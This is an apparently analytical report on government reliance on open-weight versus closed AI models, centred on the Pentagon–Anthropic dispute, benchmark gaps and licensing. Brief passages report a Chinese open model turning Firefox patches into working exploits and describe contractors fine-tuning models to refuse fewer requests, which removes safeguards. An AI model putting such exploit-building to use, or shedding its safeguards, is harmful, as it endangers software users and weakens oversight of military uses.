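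The Pentagon has responded mainly by signing up more vendors. Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president who works with the department, said officials "want to replace Anthropic with four model providers". The new suppliers include open-weight developers, which suggests that the department chose them partly for independence. But having several closed suppliers also protects the department if one withdraws, and Michael said all eight companies had promised to allow any lawful use. Because of those promises, officials had less need to give up the closed models they preferred. In October 2026, Tech Policy Press still described the military as "by and large renting access" to AI.

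Quality is probably a large part of why adoption has been limited. Forlini notes that open models perform worse than closed ones in many cases, and the strongest open models are Chinese, which the Pentagon would presumably avoid for classified work. Beam ranked 11th of the 12 open models on one independent index, according to FutureSearch. Meta released the larger Muse Spark Open a day before Beam's weights came out and called it the most capable American open model so far. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reported that both trailed the top Chinese models on a test of computer tasks, by the companies' own scores. Michael's first argument against relying on one supplier was that a department tied to a single model suffers if that model falls behind. The same argument counts against open weights while the American ones trail.

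## What governments still need from model developers

An agency with its own copy of a model can keep running it even if the developer objects. But few governments have the money and researchers to match the leading AI companies, so an agency that wants a better open model usually has to wait for a developer to publish one. The agency also has to buy chips, patch software and find people who understand the system.

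### Keeping a copy running

The hardware an agency needs depends a lot on how many people will use the model. Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights, runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). That might suit a few analysts, but serving thousands of people costs far more. In March 2026, Nathan Lambert, who was building open models at the non-profit institute Ai2, guessed that a model with two trillion weights would need eighty servers full of Nvidia chips, at $100,000 a day. His off-the-cuff estimate, from a conversation published as Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, works out to $36.5 million a year.

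Some open models also run better on one company's chips than on another's. Amazon optimised its first open-weight model, Ergo, for chips it designs. Standard free programs can run Ergo on other chips, but TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easy that would be at first. An agency using such a model could escape the developer's control but end up tied to a chip supplier.

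Governments also continue to need security fixes. A developer usually corrects a flaw in a model by releasing a new version, and an agency that keeps the old one must fine-tune the flaw away or accept it. The programs that run the model need patches too, and slow patching is becoming more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could try the same with fixes for the open software that runs AI models. A network with no outside connection is harder to reach, but its staff have to bring in every patch by hand.

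Even specialists find new open models awkward to work with. When Lambert's colleagues tried to run basic training experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, they found much of the supporting software broken and needed a few weeks to get it working. The Army's small CamoGPT team would probably need longer. An agency can hire a contractor for this work, but it may then depend on the contractor's software, as the military does on Palantir's.

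The model's developer gains little from any of these needs, because other companies sell the chips and the labour. Its main remaining leverage over the agency is its control over the next release.

### How far open models trail

The value of the next release depends partly on how quickly closed models are pulling away. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, simply because 29 days had passed. The leading American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true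 gaps are longer.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months between open and closed models on its combined index from January to May 2026. The difference in scores was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Seven months earlier, Epoch had estimated the gap at three months. These estimates don't show a steady trend. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes a cycle in which open models almost catch up and then closed developers pull ahead again. For example, DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's scale in December 2024.

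The gap is wider in hacking, which matters more to a military customer than to most. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after both estimates and matched a closed model from June on some of the institute's simulated networks, so the gap may have narrowed to about five months.

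Public tests probably overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Amazon's (2026) scores for Ergo and its rivals show how much the choice of test matters. DeepSWE tests coding, Terminal-Bench Science tests scientific tasks, and the last column gives scores on a private set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses.

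| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open, Chinese | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Open, American | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open, American | 56.6 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Beam | Open, American | 42.0 | 1.0 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |

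The two best open models beat both closed ones on DeepSWE but lose badly on the other two tests. Amazon wrote the private tasks, so Ergo's lead over Kimi on them deserves some suspicion, but Amazon had no reason to exaggerate how far Ergo trails its closed competitors. Beam, from the Pentagon's supplier Reflection, did worst of the six models on the private tasks. Mistral Large 4, a French open model, scored 39.4 on them, well above both Beam and Muse Spark Open.

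### A copy with no successor

Suppose an agency installs an open model that is four months behind the best closed model on the day its weights come out. If closed models keep improving and nobody publishes a better open one for 18 months, the agency's model can still do everything it did on the first day, but it will be 22 months behind.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open AI, published figures in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that suggest what a 22-month gap could mean. They use data from METR, an organisation that measures the longest tasks a model can finish with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a person. For closed models, this length has been doubling about every five and a half months. At that pace, it would double four times in 22 months, so the newest closed models would handle tasks 16 times as long as the agency's model could. If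 they managed 12-hour tasks, the agency's model would manage tasks of about 45 minutes. With a four-month gap, the newest models would handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. These estimates assume that the doubling continues, which is not certain.

An agency with simple work may not care if its model falls behind newer ones. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI action plan and was the other speaker in the March conversation, suspects that much consumer use of AI is close to web search, where there is a limit to how much better a model can get. Condensing maintenance documents is probably similar. Hacking and electronic warfare are different because the opponent's tools also improve, so a model that was good enough last year can lose to a newer one.

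Fine-tuning helps with missing knowledge. EdgeRunner, a contractor, used it to teach an open model a great deal about the military, but this sort of training probably can't make up for a lag of 18 months in general ability.

The example also assumes that every developer of good open models stops at the same time. If only one stops, the agency can replace that developer's model with a competitor's.

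### Meta's pause

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, then released no new model for about a year. Its next model, Muse Spark, was closed. *Life After Llama* describes this as a turn away from Llama's open strategy. Meta had meanwhile extended its permission for military use of Llama to more allies, so in September 2025 it was inviting defence ministries to adopt a line of models it was about to abandon.

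Meta later promised to open Muse Spark but had not done so by early September 2026, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026). By then Meta had published the much smaller Muse Glimmer. It trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark, a technique called distillation, according to a copy of the model card that arpecious posted in *Optime 30B*. Muse Spark Open came out on October 15, 18 months after Llama 4. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that three days earlier Meta had released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without publishing its weights.

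An agency that insisted on a large Meta model would have waited 18 months. There is no public sign that any agency lost a working Llama system in that time. In August 2026, Meta still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site, with their documentation, and still invited government agencies to write in about prohibited uses. Special Operations Command received SOFChat, which uses Llama in some settings, three months after Llama 4 came out. The Army's CamoGPT also ran models from Google and Mistral. EdgeRunner built an earlier product on Llama and used OpenAI's gpt-oss for its next one. It has not attributed the change to Meta's plans, but the change shows how easily a contractor can switch.

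Meta's pause is weak evidence about deliberate pressure, since nothing indicates that Meta meant to influence any government. It does show that withholding open weights is a clumsy way to pressure one. Meta could not withhold them from one army without withholding them from every hospital and start-up that used Llama, and the pause left room for competitors.

A developer can also release new models under different terms. Meta released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but put Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, which has commercial conditions and lets "many developers" use the model for free. RedMonk noted a similar split at Alibaba, which released a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-weight version. Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a stricter licence than its predecessor had. An agency that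 plans around permissive licences may find that only the smaller models have them.

### Chinese models and the shortage of American ones

The American government has a particular supply problem because few of the leading open-weight models are American. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) listed ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine were Chinese, and the only American one was gpt-oss. The list reflects Lambert's judgement, but Raschka's figures also show a Chinese lead, with the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

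A Chinese developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy of its model any more than Meta can. But without the training data, an agency would struggle to rule out a hidden weakness or a political slant. It would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. Ball thought the companies might need state support to keep up with leading American developers, and doubted that Beijing would pay for models that advanced and then give them away.

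The rules on using Chinese models are patchy. In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. In July 2026, *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) reported that many sources were describing White House talks about an executive order, which would probably cover only Chinese models and government use. No official source confirmed this. There was still no general ban in September, so a civilian agency could apparently run a Chinese model if its own security rules allowed it. Few officials would want to defend that choice. The government's agreements with Nvidia and Reflection and the Energy Department's project with Arcee were all with American companies.

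### Who pays for the American ones

Ball called open weights "the insurance policy" against a government or company that tries to control people's access to AI. But in March, neither he nor Lambert knew who would pay to develop open-weight models. Lambert thought Ai2's budget of around $100 million was enough for decent models but not for leading ones. Nvidia gives away models to help sell its chips, but Lambert doubted that any company would keep doing this once the total cost approached a trillion dollars.

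Lambert suggested other possible sources of money, including a billionaire donor or a consortium of companies that could each afford millions but not billions. Ball added sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds. Some countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland, were already paying for their own models, though Lambert expected these to matter more for national influence than for the frontier. Ball disliked the idea of a global consortium but thought the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had made it more likely. Foreign officials had told him they feared that an American president angry with a country such as Brazil might order companies to cut off the AI models behind its public services. That fear gives their governments a reason to want open weights, but someone would still have to pay for the training.

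Ball expected open models to do well eventually but badly over the next five years, because closed developers had more computing power, data and talent, and each of these helped them get more. Lambert agreed that the gap between open and closed models would widen, but was puzzled that it had not widened already, even though the leading American companies were spending perhaps ten times as much as the Chinese ones.

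Since then, large companies have funded more open-weight models than the conversation suggested they would. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, and Amazon published Ergo on December 1. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had told Amazon they wanted an open-weight model from an American provider. Amazon also sells the chips and cloud services that many of those customers will use to run Ergo. In March, Lambert had doubted that Reflection could make money by publishing a model and charging to install it on customers' own machines, since a closed developer can offer the same service.

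Most American open-weight models come from companies that use them to promote another business. They will keep releasing models only as long as doing so helps that business, and Meta has already changed its mind twice about whether to do it. The Energy Department's own models would be a steadier source if Congress keeps funding them and they turn out to be good.

### The dispute over restricting open releases

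The US government could also cut off the supply. In the summer of 2026 the White House was building a programme to check advanced models, and a meeting on June 9 covered open ones. According to news coverage that Lambert quotes, a representative of Reflection argued that some open models should be exempt, depending on what they could do. Lambert feared that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and thought the first such model would probably arrive within six months.

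The case for restricting open models is that users can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw a model once it turns out to be dangerous. The industry largely accepts both points. If open models trail closed ones in hacking by about half a year, defenders have that long to prepare for each new level of ability before anyone can download it. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest what some users of open models could do.

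Lambert mainly objected that an American ban would not keep the models from criminals, who could download them from China, and would mostly hurt American companies that build on open models. Only a global agreement could cap what developers publish, and there was little prospect of one. This is a strong argument against banning publication, but a much weaker one against a rule on what federal agencies may use, because the government can enforce that rule on its own staff.

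Lambert also accused Anthropic of leading a campaign against Chinese models for commercial reasons. Anthropic had complained that Chinese developers were training their models on Claude's output, and Lambert thought the company should secure its own service instead of asking Washington for help. Lambert, who has built open models for a living, has a stake in the argument too.

On July 24 a group of companies responded to the talk of restrictions with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter published by Microsoft. The signatories argue that open weights let customers avoid dependence on one provider, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to give start-ups more access to computing power, pay for shared training resources and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also concede that a developer loses control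 of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", which strongly supports the case for restrictions. The signatories reply that closed models fail too, in ways outsiders can't see, and that regulators should wait for demonstrated harms. Waiting is a poor way to handle a risk that nobody can undo, but a ban would do harm immediately for a benefit that might never come.

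The first version of the open-weights letter had 25 signatories, none of which sold access to a leading closed model, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. The list later grew to more than 250 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, as well as defence suppliers such as Palantir, Scale AI and EdgeRunner. Anthropic had still not signed. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since each publishes smaller open models and keeps its strongest ones closed.

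By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had signed the letter. Later releases fit that account. Amazon published Ergo, which scored well above both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's private tasks and so was the kind of model Lambert had expected the government to block. The government could still reconsider a ban, perhaps after a serious attack with an open model.

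A ban on releasing strong new open-weight models would leave existing copies running, but it would put every agency that holds one in the position described in the 18-month example. Agencies that needed a better model would have to return to closed vendors or ask an open developer to supply an unpublished model under contract, with whatever conditions the developer could negotiate.

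## What the open alternative does to closed vendors' restrictions

A government can benefit from open-weight models without installing one. If officials can credibly threaten to move to an open model, a closed vendor has an incentive to relax its terms. The strength of that incentive depends on how difficult and expensive the move would be for the government and on what other closed vendors offer.

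### How much restriction a customer will accept

Suppose an agency uses a closed model whose vendor forbids something the agency wants to do. Staff then have to do some work another way, and lawyers have to decide which uses the vendor allows. The agency could move to an open model with no ban, but the open model is worse, and switching means buying hardware, passing security checks and rebuilding software. The agency will put up with the ban only while it is less of a burden than the lost quality and the switch combined.

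In an invented example where the quality loss is 20 and the switching cost is 15, the vendor can impose restrictions that cost the agency up to 35 before the agency is better off leaving. If open models then improve and become easier to install, so that each figure falls to 5, the limit drops to 10. The agency would tolerate a ban that costs it 25 in the first case but not in the second. It might not have to leave, since a vendor that sees the limit falling may drop the ban to keep the contract.

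A closed rival can lower the ceiling too. Suppose the rival has a model almost as good and accepts "any lawful use", the Pentagon's preferred contract term, under which the vendor adds no limits beyond the law. The agency would lose 2 in quality and 4 from switching, so the ceiling is now 6.

| Alternative to the restricted model (invented numbers) | Quality loss | Switching cost | Costliest restrictions the agency will accept |
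|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, much worse and hard to install | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Open model, slightly worse and easy to install | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Closed rival that accepts any lawful use | 2 | 4 | 6 |

An agency with several alternatives compares the ban with the cheapest of them. Once the closed rival is available, the ceiling is the same whether moving to the open model would cost 35 or 10. The open model matters again if the rival adopts the same ban or stops selling to the agency.

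The example treats every cost as falling in a single year, but an agency pays to switch once and bears a restriction every year. A switching cost of 15 spread over five years is 3 a year, which lowers the first ceiling from 35 to 23. An agency that plans far ahead should therefore tolerate less restriction. But switching costs tend to grow as an agency builds more software around a model.

The ceiling also applies only if the customer stays. A vendor can insist on a more burdensome restriction and lose the business, as Anthropic did in 2026.

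### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years. Defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage limit, according to the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

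Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would protect people less than it seems to. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it wanted one.

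The department believed that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael also objected on practical grounds, saying that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. An officer in the middle of an operation can hardly wait for a company to answer, so if Michael's account is accurate, the limits would have restricted the military more than their wording suggests.

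Mistrust grew in January 2026, when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

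Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. If the department could do without Claude, as the first threat implied, it had no reason to force Anthropic to supply it.

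Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the classified networks, according to Schneier on Security.

### The designation and the two courts

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Hegseth went further and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

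The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August the District Court in California set aside the designation under the older law, which deals with sabotage by an adversary. It also struck down the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader 2018 law.

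The government's appeal in the California case was still pending in October. On October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic won both cases, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude, since the California judge accepted that the department may choose its own vendors.

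The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which affects how well the dispute tests the bargaining account. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges noted that Anthropic had argued publicly for AI limits since its founding and had still won military business. Amodei published a long essay on them in January 2026, and the department kept negotiating. The talks ended only when Anthropic refused the term in February. On this view, the department left because it found the restriction too burdensome.

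The California judge drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. Anthropic's limits had also been in place for two years without causing trouble, and the government threatened a designation only after the dispute was in the newspapers. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". The judge thought the government might well have made a quiet deal once it had punished Anthropic in public.

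Both accounts are probably partly right. The refusal is a good explanation for why the department wanted a different supplier, but not for why Hegseth also told contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic on non-military work. Anger at the publicity explains that better.

The designation also increased what a vendor risks by refusing. Anthropic already stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, but after the designation and the ban on contractors, it feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone. It had reason to estimate high, since it had to show serious harm to get help from a court. Even so, more than a hundred business customers wrote to it in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

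Other developers now have to consider the same risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he wanted or risk the same label, Bot Mutiny reported. This is more than a remote worry because the majority read the 2018 law as not requiring bad intent. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble motives but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". CCIA, a technology trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that American companies could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

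This makes the dispute a less clear test of competition. Rivals that accept any lawful use of their models may be competing for Anthropic's business or trying to avoid the treatment Anthropic received, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. OpenAI made its deal three days after Hegseth threatened Anthropic, so even OpenAI, the first replacement, could have had both motives.

### What replaced Claude

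On September 10, 2026, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. Work on Maven, the main targeting platform, had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September, as Vincent reported. The figure was rough, and Michael did not say whether he was counting users, systems or something else. He had a strong incentive to describe the move as a success, but he could easily have claimed it was complete, so the figure is probably roughly right.

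The replacements he named, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, were both closed. Some of the work may have gone to an open model he didn't mention, most likely Nvidia's Nemotron.

On the public evidence, the Pentagon avoided Anthropic's limits by going to other closed vendors. This case corresponds to the third row of the table in the invented example. Open weights may have strengthened the department's bargaining position, but in the court's account of the February meeting, Hegseth spoke of other vendors, not open models. The dispute is good evidence that one company's restriction does not last when rivals of similar quality are willing to omit it, but much weaker evidence about open weights. The Israeli Unit 8200's reported plan to move from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's fits the same pattern.

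It is hard to know what would have happened if OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits. The Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which Michael later called a mistake, so in February it had no substitute, closed or open, ready on its classified networks. Open models were also several months behind. The department might have compromised, particularly as Michael thought in March that the two sides were close. It might instead have carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

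Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April, suggests how much quality can matter. Anthropic presented Mythos as a tool for defending against cyberattacks, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaborating on it. The District Court cites news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Evidently some officials thought they would lose too much by going without the model. It is unclear whether the agency accepted Anthropic's two limits in return, so the episode is stronger evidence of demand for a better model than of tolerance for restrictions.

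### OpenAI and "minimal refusal rates"

Vendors and governments also bargain over limits built into the model. A contractor with open weights can train the model to refuse fewer requests, as Scale AI did with Llama, while an agency that uses a closed model normally has to ask the vendor to make that change.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One of them, an updated version of a Pentagon contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, called for a special version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The government had blacked out much of that document. Both sides signed a second document, dated February 6, 2026, agreeing to an expanded contract with the same version number, P00003.

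OpenAI denies that it agreed to the clause. A spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier draft from the department and told The Intercept, "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it". He said the final contract does not contain the clause. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft.

There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official attributed the confusion to "stray voltage or wires crossing".

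The documents are solid evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause. Even with the signed page, they are poor evidence that OpenAI accepted it, because the two sides could have removed the clause before signing P00003. Publishing the final text would settle the matter.

If OpenAI's account is true, the Pentagon dropped a demand and still signed the contract. A closed vendor could then keep at least some of its built-in limits in February 2026, even though its customer had other suppliers and could download open models for free. The department may have cared less about this demand than about "any lawful use". OpenAI also refused privately, whereas Amodei refused in a public statement the day before a deadline.

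It is also unclear what limits OpenAI kept on how the military uses its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to uphold the same safety principles over which Anthropic had lost its place. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He wrote the memo hours after losing a customer to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, Michael says that all the companies in the May agreements, including OpenAI, promised to allow any lawful use. OpenAI therefore does not seem to have a contractual right to forbid a legal use, whatever principles it kept.

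### Schneier and Sanders's argument

In their March 2026 essay, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had much to lose from their break. The leading models perform about equally well and keep overtaking one another. By their figures, users prefer one provider's best model to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times in ten. The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude with little loss. Anthropic could also leave without losing much, because a reputation for principle attracts other customers.

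Schneier and Sanders wrote that even if every big technology company refused, the Pentagon would still have the open models it had already deployed. So no company's refusal, and perhaps not even a joint refusal, can keep AI out of surveillance or autonomous weapons for long. They concluded that people who object to these uses should ask Congress to restrict them by law instead of relying on a company's ethics. They also thought that, since nobody expects a hand grenade to come with ethical limits, the Pentagon could reasonably demand products that meet its needs.

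Events have largely supported Schneier and Sanders on Claude, since the Pentagon found other suppliers and moved most of its classified work within about six months. They were less right about Anthropic, because the government did more than switch suppliers. They recognised this danger and called the Pentagon's threats "vindictive".

The argument is weaker on open models. The six-in-ten preference comes from people comparing answers, often to fairly easy questions, and a model that is nearly as pleasant to chat with can still fail at long or difficult tasks. Their essay also barely covers switching costs, which are probably higher for an open model than for a closed one whose vendor sends engineers to install it. If every closed vendor refused the same use, the Pentagon could fall back on open weights, but it would have to accept an older standard of performance and do much more of the work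 itself. That might be good enough for summarising intercepted messages. But Amodei worried that even Claude was not reliable enough to control a weapon, and a weaker model would be a worse choice still.

Open weights limit how much closed vendors could achieve by acting together. The vendors are not currently doing so, and the limit has had no effect.

### What a refusal can still do

A vendor that cannot prevent a use may still make it slower, more expensive and more public. In early March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a deadline that fell at the start of September. By Michael's estimate, about a tenth of the classified work had not yet been moved more than a week after the deadline. The department was also fighting a war when it began replacing the only model it had on its classified networks. In April the D.C. Circuit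 cited the "active military conflict" as a reason not to interfere.

Contractors were harmed too. Trade associations told the California court that the government's actions had led to cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some companies had to rebuild products containing work done with Claude. But much of this harm came from the government's punishment of Anthropic, not from the refusal. Amodei had offered an orderly handover, which would have caused far less disruption.

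A later refusal would probably cause less delay, because the Pentagon now has several suppliers for its classified networks and could move work to a model that had already passed its security checks. In terms of the invented example, the department has incurred a large switching cost once and made the next one smaller, which lowers the ceiling on the restrictions that each vendor it still uses can impose.

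The publicity from a refusal may last longer. Because Anthropic refused, the public learned that the Pentagon would not give up its freedom to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons where the law allows it. Emails between Michael and Amodei became court evidence. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, and protesters gathered at the Capitol over OpenAI's contract. None of this stopped the department. Publicity restrains a government only if legislators or voters act on it, but they need to know about a dispute before they can act.

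A department that downloads an open model under a permissive licence does not have to negotiate its use with the developer. It does not need to reveal which uses it wants to keep available, and the developer has no contract to refuse and no refusal to make public. Congress or the courts might still learn of those uses, but not through a vendor's objection.

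## Who can stop a government's own copy

A developer may want an agency to stop using a model because it has found that the model is dangerous. If the developer hosts the model, it can install a fix or shut the service off. It can't do either to a copy of open weights on an air-gapped network, so the decision is left to the people who control that copy, and they may not know anything is wrong.

### A fault found after release

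In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers that its open-weight model sometimes leaves out entries when it condenses a very long list. Most users would only be annoyed, but three military offices use the model to summarise files on possible targets, and those files list nearby hospitals and other protected sites. The first office downloaded the weights itself, the second bought a fine-tuned version from a contractor, and the third runs the model in a classified cloud.

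The developer would probably start by publishing a warning on the model's download page. The developer has no list of who holds copies. The website counts downloads, but people can share the file afterwards, and the contractor may have sold its version under another name. A developer whose closed model runs on an air-gapped network could not switch the model off either, but would at least know which customer to call.

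The warning then has to reach someone who knows the office's software contains this model, and the officer reading the summaries probably doesn't know. It might also reach an enemy, who could plant very long documents where American forces were likely to capture them and hope the model overlooked the important parts. Software companies often reduce this risk by telling affected customers privately before telling the public, but that requires knowing who the customers are.

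The developer can also train a corrected version and publish it. Staff at the first office would have to carry the file in by hand, test it and replace the old one. The second office would wait longer, because its contractor fine-tuned the old weights and would have to repeat the work on the new ones. Either office could act without the developer by training the fault away or having people read the lists. A customer with a closed model could also go back to reading the lists, but it would normally have to wait for the vendor to fix the model.

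Beyond that, the developer can ask people to stop. It can take down its download page, though copies would remain on other sites. Even if it could terminate the licence, the file would keep working, and the most the developer could expect from a US agency is money. It can't patch the three copies, switch them off, or tell whether the contractor's fine-tuning removed the fault or made it worse.

### What shutdown laws would cover

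In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a shutdown switch for some AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would initially have applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and its derivatives, which included unmodified copies. But the requirement covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it would not have applied to the three offices' copies in the invented case, which the developer does not control.

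Under SB 1047, a contractor that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a developer and needed a way to shut down the copies it controlled. Fine-tuning a laptop-sized model, as EdgeRunner did, takes far less computing. A government agency could not have become a developer no matter how much training it did, because the bill defined a developer as a "person" and limited "person" to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups.

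SB 1047 dealt with open weights mainly before release. It would have barred developers from publishing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and required their tests to account for later modifications. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by the bill's supporters, explains that a developer could publish the weights if it tested the model and reasonably concluded that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. Such testing might keep a very dangerous model off the internet, but it wouldn't help with a fault that the tests missed.

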